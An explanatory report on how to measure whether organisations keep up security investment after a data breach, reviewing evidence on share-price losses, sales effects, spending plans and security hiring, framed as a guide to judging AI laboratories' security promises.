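# Security investment after a breach: whether organisations keep it up, and what that predicts for AI laboratories' promises

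## How to tell whether security investment lasts after a breach

A breach is unauthorised access to an organisation's data, systems or networks. Organisations that suffer one usually promise more security investment, which means putting more money, staff, products and management attention into preventing, detecting and recovering from breaches. How much they then invest, and how long they keep it up, matters to the customers whose data leaked and to the regulators who accept such promises in settlements. It also matters for judging AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, because some have made similar promises after their own incidents.

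Comparing an organisation's security spending before a breach with its spending a few years later makes almost every organisation look good, because security spending has risen nearly everywhere. The market research firm Gartner (2025) put world spending on information security at about $193 billion in 2024 and $213 billion in 2025, and by September 2026 its forecast for 2026 was $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* from IANS (2025), a research firm that surveys chief information security officers every year, shows average budgets growing by 16%, 17%, 6%, 8% and 4% in successive years from 2021 to 2025. A budget that grew at those rates would have ended the five years about 62% higher, whether or not the organisation had been breached.

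Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021) warn in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, a guide to evaluating health policies, that comparing a few measurements from before and after an event is prone to bias because it ignores trends already under way. Some of those trends can look like a response to a breach. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner now expects spending on firewalls to grow 13.4% in 2027 because many existing firewalls cannot run the new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A firm that suffered a breach in 2025 and buys firewalls in 2027 may be responding to the breach or replacing old equipment, as other firms are.

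The quantity to look for is excess investment, which is the amount a breached organisation invests beyond what it would have invested without the breach. Nobody can observe what it would have invested, so researchers have to estimate it from similar organisations that had no breach.

### Difference-in-differences and the half-life

The usual method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the breached group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. An invented example, in any unit of money:

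| | Before the breach | One year after | Three years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breached firm | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Similar firms without a breach | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Excess investment | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The breached firm's spending rises from 10 before the breach to 15 after one year and 16 after three. Its peers add 1 in the first year and 5 over all three years, so the firm's excess increase over its peers falls from 4 to 1. The following sections call this fall in the excess "decay", which can happen even if the firm never cuts its budget.

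A half-life puts a speed on the decay. It is the time in which excess investment falls by half, and if the fall is steady in proportion, then

excess(t) = excess(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where t is the time since the first measurement and h is the half-life. Start the clock one year after the breach, when the excess is 4. Two years later it is 1, so 1 = 4 × 2^(−2/h). A quarter is 2^(−2), which makes 2/h equal to 2 and h equal to one year.

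A small error in measuring the peers' spending causes a large error in that estimate of how long the investment lasts. If the peers had spent 14 in the third year instead of 15, the excess would have been 2 and the half-life two years. If they had spent 13, the half-life would have been nearly five years.

The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of peers. The method assumes that, without the breach, the firm's spending would have moved in parallel with theirs. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) lists possible violations of these "parallel trends" among the main concerns of recent work on the method. Breached firms are not a random sample. In the job-advertisement data used in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues), they posted about 129 vacancies a month, compared with about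 11 for other firms. Subtracting the peers' change in spending removes the effect of a constant gap in size, but large firms may also be growing their security teams faster for reasons unrelated to breaches.

An organisation's peers can also react to its breach. If neighbouring hospitals read about one hospital's breach and buy the same monitoring software, the measured excess shrinks even though no hospital has cut its spending. In the invented example, the whole fall comes from the peers catching up. One fair reading is that spending would have risen anyway, and the breach brought the rise forward by a couple of years.

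### Spikes, steps and slow build-ups

Excess investment can follow three broad paths, which match shapes that Schaffer and colleagues define for any event in a series of measurements. In a temporary spike (their "pulse"), investment jumps and then returns to its old level, either at once or gradually. In a lasting step, it jumps and stays at the new level. In a slow build-up (their "ramp"), it starts small and grows, as it might when a firm spends two years recruiting a security team. The half-life describes only a spike that decays gradually. It is infinite for a step and has no meaning for a build-up until the growth stops.

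The same event can change one measure briefly and another for good. Schaffer and colleagues cite their earlier finding that bad publicity about statins, the cholesterol drugs, led to a temporary jump in patients stopping treatment but a lasting drop in the quantity dispensed. After a breach, consultants' fees might rise briefly while headcount rises and stays higher. A researcher who looked only at the fees would conclude that the response had faded.

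Whether extra security spending lasts depends largely on whether the costs recur. Forensic investigations, legal advice and the replacement of compromised machines are one-off costs, while salaries and software subscriptions return every year. Suppose that the firm in the table spent 3 of its extra 4 on rebuilding a network and 1 on two new analysts. The rebuilding ends, the analysts stay, and the excess falls from 4 to 1 as before. The half-life formula still gives one year and predicts an excess of 0.5 a year later, but the actual excess would still be 1. A half-life can always be fitted to two later measurements, so it takes at least a third to test whether the excess has one.

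A fall in spending need not mean neglect, because a finished repair no longer needs its budget. IANS similarly attributes part of the recent slowdown in security budgets across organisations generally to the fact that many, especially in regulated industries, have their basic systems in place and have moved from large projects to running costs. A fall is worrying when it affects continuing needs, such as monitoring, prompt installation of security updates, and enough people to do both. In the IANS survey, staff, software and outsourcing make up 80% of the average security budget, so a lasting increase should appear in those categories.

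### Absolute spending and share of revenue

Whether a security budget appears to have grown depends on how it is measured. In 2025 the average security budget in the IANS survey grew by 4%, but it stayed at 0.69% of revenue and fell from 11.9% to 10.9% of IT spending. That was the first fall in five years, and IANS attributes it to a rebound in other IT spending, driven by AI and cloud computing. Someone could therefore use the same survey to argue either that companies were neglecting security or that they weren't.

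Absolute security spending is the better guide to whether a firm can pay for the work it promised. Because a larger firm usually has more to protect, spending as a share of revenue better shows whether security has kept its priority as the firm grows. But that share can also rise because revenue falls. If customers leave after a breach and revenue drops by a tenth, an unchanged security budget becomes a larger share of revenue, and the firm appears to have responded without spending any more than before.

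### What researchers can measure

All of this supposes that somebody knows what the firm spends. Usually nobody outside does, and the studies rely on whatever leaves a trace.

Budget figures come mainly from surveys in which security chiefs report their own numbers, and the results depend heavily on who replies. IANS counted retail and hospitality among the sectors with the slowest budget growth in 2025, but a benchmark from that sector's own security association, which Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* summarises, shows security spending rising from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in the same year. Only 47% of the chiefs in the IANS survey had a growing budget in 2025, whereas the consultancy BCG found more than 80% of about 300 security leaders still increasing theirs into 2027. Both may be right, since the surveys cover different people and partly different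 years, but we can't tell from either figure what a particular breached firm did.

Spending is also a poor measure of activity. Wang, Peng and colleagues, in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, found that firms spend more intensively on IT after a breach but start fewer new IT projects. Headcount measures the work more directly, but it leaves out tools and depends on whether contractors are included.

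Job advertisements are dated and describe the skills wanted, and researchers can collect them for private firms as well as listed ones. But they record only an intention to hire. A vacancy may stay empty, one advertisement may bring in several people, and advertisements don't show when a firm trains its existing staff or pays an outside security company. Bana and colleagues expect their estimates to be too low because they miss outsourcing.

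Market-research databases list the security products at each company site. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) used one such database to compare firms before and after ransomware attacks. They acknowledge that some products may be missing, that several firewalls count as several products although they do one job, that records are accurate only to the nearest year, and that the classification changed between their two years of data. The classification change would make a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable, but it affects difference-in-differences less because it applies to both the attacked firms and the comparison group. The database cannot show whether anyone has configured a product properly or looks at its alerts. According to a recruiter quoted by IANS, security chiefs often have money for tools but not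 for the people to use them fully.

Changes to boards and senior management are easier to date, since listed companies have to report many of them, but a new board committee may meet twice a year and change nothing. *Learning from Digital Failures?*, a study of 8,760 listed US firms, more usefully examines whether replacing the chief technology officer works as a response, instead of counting the replacement as an improvement in itself.

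Security ratings seem to solve the problem of short studies, because rating companies such as BitSight continuously collect data on thousands of organisations, whether or not they have been breached. They scan for signs of weak security visible from the internet, such as exposed services and mail server settings, and turn the results into a score. BitSight says that companies scoring 400 or below, on a scale from 250 to 900, are five times as likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach as those scoring 700 or above. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, used BitSight's data on nearly 37,000 organisations and found that visible faults, such as badly configured encryption, were associated with infections by botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They argued that weak security practice probably explained both, and did not claim that the faults caused the infections.

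Still, the objections to ratings are serious. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) notes that they miss much of a company's internal security, where much of the work after a breach is done. Edwards and colleagues describe how hard it is to match internet addresses to the right organisation, particularly once it uses cloud services, so a firm that moves its systems to a cloud provider may see its rating change without any change in its security. The scoring formulas are also secret. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Cyber third-party risk management* compared several vendors and found that they disagreed substantially about the same organisations. Hanad and colleagues are building a tool to predict how much a given repair would raise a firm's score. This is a reasonable service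 to sell, but it also makes it easier to raise the score without much improving security.

Repeat breaches are the outcome everyone cares about, and researchers have enough of them to analyse. UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies* describes a study of 1,014 incidents at US companies between 2021 and 2024. But repeat breaches can be a misleading measure of investment. A firm that buys better detection will find intrusions it used to miss, so for a while its record may look worse than that of a firm that bought nothing.

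### Substantive and symbolic responses

A firm can score well on several of these measures without fixing the weakness that let the attackers in. Bana and colleagues distinguish substantive responses, which address that weakness, from symbolic ones, which mainly repair the firm's reputation or legal standing. They compare the two to a house with a burglar alarm and a house with only the alarm sticker. They count job advertisements for security analysts as substantive and those for lawyers or public relations staff as symbolic. They also cite earlier work in which symbolic adoption of security technology did less to prevent breaches.

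The line between substantive and symbolic hiring is rough. A lawyer may write security requirements into every supplier's contract, which is a real protection, while an analyst may spend the year filling in compliance forms. Bana and colleagues refer only to "relatively more symbolic" hiring. The distinction is still worth considering alongside duration, because an investment can last for ten years and remain symbolic throughout.

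### Where the data run out

Few firms disclose security budgets, and customers and investors have no good way to observe them. Bana and colleagues say that the vast majority of breaches also go undetected or unreported, especially those that involve no customer data, so the studies describe firms whose breaches became known. Every comparison group presumably includes some firms with unreported breaches, and if those firms responded by investing more in security, the estimated excess is too small. US states introduced breach notification laws one by one between 2002 and 2018, so a rise in recorded breaches over those years is partly a rise in disclosure.

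Even the starting date is uncertain. Researchers normally know when a firm announced a breach, but the firm may have found out a month or two earlier and already begun some of the extra spending. That spending then counts as part of the "before" period and lowers the estimate again.

The worst gap for measuring persistence is in the data from long after the breach. Bana and colleagues follow firms for six months after the announcement. Hajizada and colleagues go further, to 2022 for attacks in 2019 and 2020, but make only one later observation. That gives one figure for excess investment, like the 4 in the invented example without the 1, which is not enough to calculate a half-life.

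## The first weeks: what a breach costs in share price and sales

Researchers have much better data on the first weeks after a breach than on the years that follow, because share prices are public every trading day. Many studies measure how much market value breached firms lose, and a few look at their sales. Much of the financial pressure to invest in security comes from these losses.

A hypothetical firm worth $10 billion is considering a monitoring system that would cut its yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 3%. If a breach costs shareholders 1% of the firm's value, or $100 million, the system is worth up to $2 million a year to them. Published estimates of that loss span the range from 0.3% to 5%, which would put the system's worth anywhere from $600,000 to $10 million a year.

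How long the share price stays down also matters. If it recovers within two weeks, only shareholders who sold in the meantime have lost money. A security chief who wants a third year of extra spending then can't make much of a case by pointing to the drop.

US laws that force firms to disclose breaches depend on the same kind of pressure. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests the theory that firms protect data better because they expect customers to leave once a breach becomes public.

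### How a share-price event study works

A share-price event study measures how far a share's return around an announcement departs from the return expected without it. Bohn and Schiereck (2022), in *Regulation of data breach publication*, a study of US healthcare companies, follow the usual steps. They take the 120 days before the event and fit a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

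expected return = a + b × market return

Here b is the share's sensitivity to the market, and a is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers then choose an event window, often the day before the announcement to the day after, and add up the abnormal returns within it. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return. In an invented example with a = 0 and b = 1.2:

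| | Day before | Announcement day | Day after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market return | +0.5% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −1.0% |
| Expected return | +0.6% | −1.2% | −0.6% | −1.2% |
| Actual return | +0.4% | −2.0% | −0.5% | −2.1% |
| Abnormal return | −0.2% | −0.8% | +0.1% | −0.9% |

The share price fell 2.1%, but the market's fall explains 1.2 percentage points of that. The method attributes the other 0.9 points to the breach, a loss of $90 million for a firm worth $10 billion.

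Most studies use windows of a few days because other news soon obscures the effect. Suppose a share typically moves 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Those movements have a standard deviation of about 3.5% over three days and about 32% over 250 trading days. Averaging across many breaches helps, but even with 176 breaches the one-year average would have a standard error of about 2.4%, so a true loss of 3% would be hard to tell from chance.

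### The average loss

*Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found that the gap in returns between breached companies and similar ones disappeared within days, except after a few catastrophic breaches. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hilary, Segal and Zhang found in 2016 that the share-price reaction was statistically significant but economically small. *HACKED* (Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) used an international sample, and *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) compared breaches with other events that damage a firm's reputation.

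| Study | Sample | Window | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richardson and colleagues | 827 disclosures by 417 US companies | A few days | Loss of less than 0.3% |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 cyberattacks and privacy violations, 2011–2022 | The day after | Loss of 0.25% |
| Celeny and colleagues | 167 incidents at 73 North American firms, 2012–2022 | Three days | Loss of 0.7% to 0.9% |
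| Akey and colleagues | Data breaches | Around the breach | Loss of 1% to 1.5% |

The average loss was 0.95% in a meta-analysis of 63 studies cited in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025), so the figures in the table are fairly typical.

Even these small losses may be partly an artefact. The usual statistical tests assume that firms' abnormal returns are independent and that shares are no more volatile than normal around the event. Neither assumption holds well for breaches, because the affected firms tend to be similar and the news makes their share prices more volatile. When Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, they could no longer distinguish the average loss from zero, though they still found a loss of about 1.3% for incidents in which data leaked. They also highlight a loss of 5.2% in healthcare, but it is not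 statistically significant in their main regression. In an updated version, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues keep these results and conclude that markets price cyber risk "selectively".

Losses sound much worse in dollars, but a few giant companies dominate the averages. For the data breaches in Celeny and colleagues' sample, the average loss was $1.9 billion and the median was only $105 million. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 incidents at US listed firms and estimated an average loss of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days.

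Investors may also have become used to breaches, though the evidence is suggestive at best. Bohn and Schiereck cite an early study of 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001, in which firms lost 2.1% within two days. They also cite one finding that losses shrank after US states made notification compulsory, and another that reactions grew harsher until 2013 and then milder. However, Celeny and colleagues found no trend between 2012 and 2022.

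Summaries of this research often confuse a share price that has stopped falling with one that has recovered. Akyildirim and colleagues found a recovery, with returns back at their earlier level about ten days after the initial drop. But Celeny and colleagues found that abnormal returns went back to around zero within days, which means that the shares stopped falling but didn't regain what they had lost. The cumulative return in their sample over eleven days ended near zero only because the shares had been rising before the news.

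### Larger and longer losses

In *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value*, Mishra (2026) reaches a very different conclusion about how long share prices suffer. The study, by ISS, a firm that advises investors and companies, covers 176 incidents between 2022 and 2024 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US share index. Each incident affected at least 10,000 people. The breached companies were slightly ahead of the index average one trading day after disclosure, but 0.8% behind after 51 days and 4.9% behind after 251.

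If that gap is real, the pressure to invest builds for a year, but there are reasons to doubt it. ISS compared the companies with a simple average of the index and did not estimate an expected return for each share. By the rough calculation above, 4.9% is only about two standard errors from zero, and even that overstates the strength of the result, because more than half of the incidents were in finance and healthcare, where shares tend to move together. The results also differ by sector. In healthcare the gap peaked at 8.3% after 205 days and had shrunk to 2.1% by day 299, when it was still about 8% in finance. ISS also sells cyber risk scores, so it has a commercial interest in finding large losses.

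Still, a slow decline is possible, because some costs surface late. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements*, found that the fall in earnings after ransomware attacks was clearest two to three quarters later. They cite research on banks that found an average of 184 days between discovering an incident and recording the loss in the accounts. Investors who learn of those losses from quarterly results would lower the share price months after the breach. Other one-year estimates include a loss of 3.5%, cited by Celeny and colleagues, and one of 15% to 18%, cited in the paper on DeFi crime, a spread too wide to support any particular number.

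Very large early losses are rare. Akyildirim and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the US credit reporting agency, which announced in September 2017 that hackers had accessed the personal data of about 143 million people. Its shares fell 33% in two weeks. Investors may have reacted so strongly because Equifax's whole business is holding such data.

Small companies seem to be the other exception. Since 2023, US listed companies have had to report breaches that they judge material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) collected 54 of these reports and measured the change in share price from the day before filing to five trading days after. The average fall was 3.1%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.5%, while larger ones gained 0.4%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Block did not subtract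 market movements and only 24 of the reports came from small companies. But the gap between small and large companies is big enough to take seriously, and it suggests that the companies under most pressure to improve security are often those with the least money for it.

Firms usually choose how a breach becomes public, which affects all of these averages. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research that separated attacks disclosed by the firm from attacks the firm hid but others later discovered. The hidden attacks brought significant losses. Firms presumably hide the worst attacks, so averages based on voluntary disclosures probably understate the losses.

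### Choosing a busy news day

Firms that do disclose a breach can still choose the day. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, examined US announcements between 2008 and 2018 and used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how crowded each day's news was. They looked only at the predictable part of the crowding, because a firm can plan around a scheduled event but not an earthquake. Firms announced 4.44% more breaches on days when predictable crowding was one standard deviation higher. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, breaches with internal causes, and leaks of health data or login details. Corzo (2023), in *When A Busy News Day May Benefit A Business*, gives Schuetz's example of Facebook, which announced breaches during Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings.

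An increase of 4.44% means that most firms were probably not timing their disclosures for busy news days. Those that did benefited, because the median loss in market value was $347 million on a day with average news and $85 million, about three quarters less, on a day one standard deviation busier. Firms can also offset the fall in their share price by releasing more good news on the day of disclosure, according to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

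Timing therefore partly explains why the average penalty looks so small, and it also weakens the incentive to improve security. Schuetz argues, in a summary from the Technical University of Munich (2022), that announcing a breach on a busy news day spares both the firm and its competitors public pressure to improve. In INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers*, Foerderer proposes shortening the disclosure deadline from 30 days to three, which would leave firms little time to wait for such a day.

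### What happens to sales

Customers could punish a firm even if investors don't. Hydari and colleagues tested this at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer, from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. The breach affected every store, so they couldn't compare affected stores with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 stores farther away, over 20 weeks around the disclosure. Angry customers can switch much more easily when a Lowe's is nearby.

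Sales at the exposed stores did not fall relative to the others. Hydari and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws may not work as their supporters expect. One retailer is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the sales estimate is imprecise. Its standard error allows for a fall of about 16% or a rise of about 19%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a drop of more than about 5%. The design would also miss any loss that affected all stores equally. So customers did not leave Home Depot for Lowe's in large numbers, but a modest loss of trade remains possible.

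Dominik Molitor of Fordham University studied a larger breach in the hotel industry, which exposed over 380 million customer records. According to the abstract of a talk at Stevens Institute of Technology, revenue fell after the disclosure, stayed down for about two months and then recovered. Sales may therefore have recovered by the time such a company sets its next annual budget. Hydari and colleagues cite a similar pattern at a retailer where a breach affected only one sales channel. Customers spent less there and moved to the firm's other channels, but the effect faded over time.

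Ransomware differs from a data breach because it can stop a firm from trading. Mutallimov and colleagues compared firms hit in 338 incidents with similar unaffected firms over the following four quarters. They found no lasting fall in operating income after data breaches. After ransomware, revenue had fallen about 13% relative to the comparison firms by the fourth quarter, though that estimate rests on only 58 observations. A firm that had to stop operating has a reason to invest in security even if its customers don't care about privacy.

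### What pressure is left

Once the share price and sales have settled, the financial case for more security spending depends on what the next breach would cost. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that first attacks cost firms more than later ones, which would give managers less to fear from a second. But Akyildirim and colleagues found the largest falls among companies with repeated incidents.

For an ordinary breach the direct costs are modest too. Celeny and colleagues cite Sasha Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 incidents, which found an average cost of $6 million. The median was only $170,000, roughly what a typical firm spends on IT security in a year. At that cost, a small security budget can be sensible. California State University, Long Beach's *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think* quotes Jason Spaltro, head of information security at Sony, making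 this argument: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." The reasoning is sound for the firm if the $1 million estimate is right, but it leaves out the harm to the people whose data leaks.

A firm can also repair its reputation without improving its security. Akey and colleagues found that breached firms did improve their IT security, but also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years, much longer than most of the share-price effects above lasted.

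*Reassessing information security perceptions following a data breach announcement* (Shaikh, Joseph and Kang, 2026) provides the best evidence of a continuing reward for better security. It covers 485 breach announcements by listed US companies between 2005 and 2018, and tracks media coverage of each company's security for six months. According to Nanyang Technological University's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026), companies with more favourable coverage had lower firm-specific risk, the part of a share's volatility that general market movements don't explain. Long delays before disclosure raised that risk, and fast disclosure increased the effect of later improvements.

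This gives managers a reason to keep working on security after the share price has recovered, because investors seem to keep judging the response. Other research suggests the same. Mutallimov and colleagues cite a finding that investors see announcements of security investment after a breach as adding value. Celeny and colleagues cite a study of US municipalities in which borrowing costs did not react within 30 days of a cyberattack but fell over the next 24 months as IT spending rose.

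But Shaikh and colleagues measured coverage and risk over the same six months, so the link may partly run the other way, with lower-risk companies getting more favourable coverage. Media coverage also reflects only what a company makes visible. A new certificate and a press release might bring the same reward as a properly staffed monitoring team, which would favour symbolic responses over substantive ones. Six months is also shorter than one budget cycle, although Nanyang Technological University describes the effect as long-term.

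In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that the market reaction was short-lived, while changes in company policies lasted up to five years. Market pressure alone would give most firms little reason to keep up extra investment past the first year, so something else must sustain those changes. The most likely causes are pressures on managers, such as the smaller bonuses and closer risk oversight that Kamiya and colleagues studied, and the public scrutiny that Bana and colleagues link to hiring.

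## The first year: spending plans, purchases and hiring

Share prices and sales have often settled by the time a breached organisation sets its next annual budget. Even so, about half to two thirds of breached organisations tell researchers that they plan to spend more on security. Reports of what organisations did after a breach, and the jobs they advertised, suggest a much smaller response.

### Plans to spend more

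Every year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews managers at about 600 breached organisations for a study that the technology company IBM sponsors and publishes. It asks them whether their organisation will increase its security investment after the breach. In 2026, 64% of 602 organisations planned to, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives shares of 49% for 2025 and 63% for 2024. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) says the 2024 share was 23.5% higher than the previous year's, which makes the 2023 share about 51%.

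IBM suggested in 2024 that organisations had realised how much lost business and fines were costing them, and in 2025 that they had become more disciplined about which projects to fund. Neither explanation may be needed, because the figures could have changed simply because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year. IBM acknowledges that the sampling isn't scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The four figures are still good evidence that such plans are common after a breach, but they reveal little about any trend.

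IBM's 2025 report also lists the 49% as the share of organisations "investing in security post breach", although the question was about what they planned to do. IBM sells security software and services, and its article on the 2026 results, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), ends with links to them. It isn't obvious whether this interest would push the figure up or down, because IBM could use a high figure to suggest that everyone else is spending more or a low one as a warning. IBM (2025) announced the 49% under the heading "Security Investments Stall Amid Rising AI Risks".

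A more basic problem is that a planned increase may not be excess investment, because the organisation might have spent more anyway. Every organisation in IBM's study has had a breach, so there is no comparison group. IBM's 49% for 2025 is close to the 47% of security chiefs who reported growing budgets to IANS, and well below BCG's figure, even though most organisations in those two surveys had presumably not had a recent breach. The samples differ too much for a proper test, but these figures give no sign that a breach makes an increase more likely.

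Organisations more often planned to buy tools than to hire. Among those that planned to spend more in 2025, 43% wanted tools for detecting and responding to threats, 37% wanted data protection tools, and 33% wanted staff training. Only 27% planned to hire specialists, which is about 13% of all the breached organisations. Some of those hires probably never happened, because 48% of organisations in the study had a serious shortage of security skills. Priorities can also change quickly. According to IBM, more than half of organisations in 2026 planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after a breach, an increase of 88% on the year before.

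### Fear of AI compared with experience of a breach

In May 2026 Ponemon contacted the 602 organisations again, and 456 answered questions about what frontier AI (the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic's Mythos) can do in cyberattacks. IBM reports that 85% of organisations planned to increase security spending after learning of these abilities, compared with the 64% who planned to after their own breach. IBM takes this as a sign that organisations are starting to act on future risks instead of waiting for an incident.

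The comparison is weaker than it looks. Only 356 of the 456 organisations were aware of recent reports about such models, and IBM's announcement does not make clear whether the 85% refers to all 456 or only to those 356. If it refers to the 356, about 303 organisations planned an increase, which is 66% of everyone who replied and almost the same as the 64%. An organisation that had already decided to spend more after its breach could also have answered yes both times without planning a second increase. And the 146 organisations that didn't reply may have been less worried about AI.

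If organisations without a breach are likewise spending more on security in response to AI, the effect of breaches will also become harder to measure, because the gap in spending between breached and unbreached organisations will shrink.

### What UK firms did

*Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used data from 2018 to 2020 from a UK government survey, which interviewed a random sample of organisations by telephone. Each firm described its most disruptive breach or attack of the past 12 months and what it had done since to prevent another. Of 722 firms, 4.2%, or about 30, had increased cybersecurity spending.

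The gap between 64% and 4% has much more to do with the severity of the incidents than with the country. The country matters little, because 61% of the UK organisations in the 2026 study planned to spend more, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). On the government survey's cost scale, the average answer was close to the £1,000 to £5,000 band, while the average breach in IBM's UK sample cost £3.13 million. For 31% of the firms in the government data, the worst incident was phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Some of those attempts presumably failed and so gave nobody unauthorised access.

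The 4% may also be too low. Some firms had had only a few weeks to react, and a firm that spent money on new antivirus software might have picked a different answer from the list. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from plans that were never carried out, because neither survey asked the same organisations about their plans and later about their budgets.

Shaikh and Siponen examined which breaches lead firms to spend more on security. They expected firms to treat a cheap breach as a fault to repair and a costly one as a reason to rethink their security as a whole. A repair may cost almost nothing if it only involves changing passwords, access rights or software settings. They also expected a costly breach to have more effect if an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, had discovered it, because the firm would have more reason to doubt its defences.

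They tested both ideas with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The survey recorded costs in 12 steps, from less than £100 to £5 million or more. The coefficient for cost was 0.237, so each step up multiplied the odds of extra spending by e^0.237, or about 1.27.

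Suppose a firm whose breach cost £1,000 to £5,000 has the average 4.2% chance of spending more. If the breach had instead cost £100,000 to £500,000, five steps higher, the odds would be about 3.3 times as high and the chance about 12.5%. Seven out of eight such firms would still report no increase.

Cost mattered more when an outsider had found the breach. Each step then multiplied the odds by about 1.69, compared with 1.12 when the firm had found the breach itself. The classification is debatable because Shaikh and Siponen counted external IT providers as outsiders. A firm promptly warned by a security company it pays to watch its network would therefore be grouped with firms that had failed to notice a breach.

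The published p-values make these results look stronger than they are. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero by chance. A two-sided test counts chance results in both directions, and a one-sided test halves the p-value by counting only those in the predicted direction. For the effect of cost, the coefficient of 0.237 and standard error of 0.099 give a two-sided p-value of about 0.017, but the paper reports 0.008. For discovery by outsiders, the same calculation gives about 0.09, and the paper reports 0.044. Both published figures match one-sided tests, but the p-value for cost in the paper's final model matches a two-sided test.

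A one-sided test can be legitimate when the researchers predicted the direction, as they did here. Under the usual two-sided test, the effect of cost is still significant at the conventional 5% level, but the effect of outside discovery is not. The model also estimates about 20 coefficients from a sample in which only about 30 firms had raised spending, so a few different answers could have changed the results noticeably.

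After 2020 the government dropped some of the questions this analysis relies on, so it can't simply be extended to the present. Newer editions still cover whether organisations took any action. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, phishing remained by far the most common type of breach or attack, affecting 38% of businesses. According to the law-firm site Alston Privacy, 61% of businesses acted to prevent future incidents, most often by training staff or making other changes involving people. Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey* reports that extra training was also the most common step in the previous edition, taken by 32% of businesses and 38% of charities.

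Training is a sensible response to phishing and may cost little. Its effect fades as people forget and new staff arrive, so a single course in the months after a breach is closer to a temporary spike than a lasting increase. The survey records that a business held training, but not whether it held any the following year.

### What firms advertised for

Bana and colleagues have the best evidence on the first months, because they compared breached firms with others over the same period. They combined about 200 million US job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list of publicly reported breaches. After leaving out employers with fewer than 100 advertisements over the whole period, they had 1,435 breached firms and 87,628 firms without a recorded breach. Their model, in simplified form, is

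security job advertised = β × after the breach + firm effect + year effect + industry-and-month effect

The left side is 1 if a firm advertised at least one security job in a given month and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as size. The year effect removes general changes in hiring, and the last term removes each industry's seasonal pattern. β is the change in the probability of advertising associated with a breach. Bana and colleagues used only each firm's first recorded breach and looked at the six months on either side of its announcement.

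The table gives the changes for breached firms relative to the others, in percentage points:

| | First quarter after the breach | Second quarter | Six months as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security jobs | +1.3 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| Any job that requires security skills | +1.2 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| Legal and public relations jobs | +1.5 | +4.0 | +2.1 |

These effects are small. Over the whole period, breached firms advertised a security job in about 25% of months. A rise of 2.1 percentage points means that, in a typical month after a breach, about 27 of every 100 such firms would advertise one, instead of 25.

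Security's share of breached firms' job advertisements rose only from 2.26% in the six months before a breach to 2.35% in the six months after. The number of security advertisements rose by 31%, but advertisements for jobs of all kinds rose by 26%, so a simple before-and-after count of security advertisements would have made the response look much bigger.

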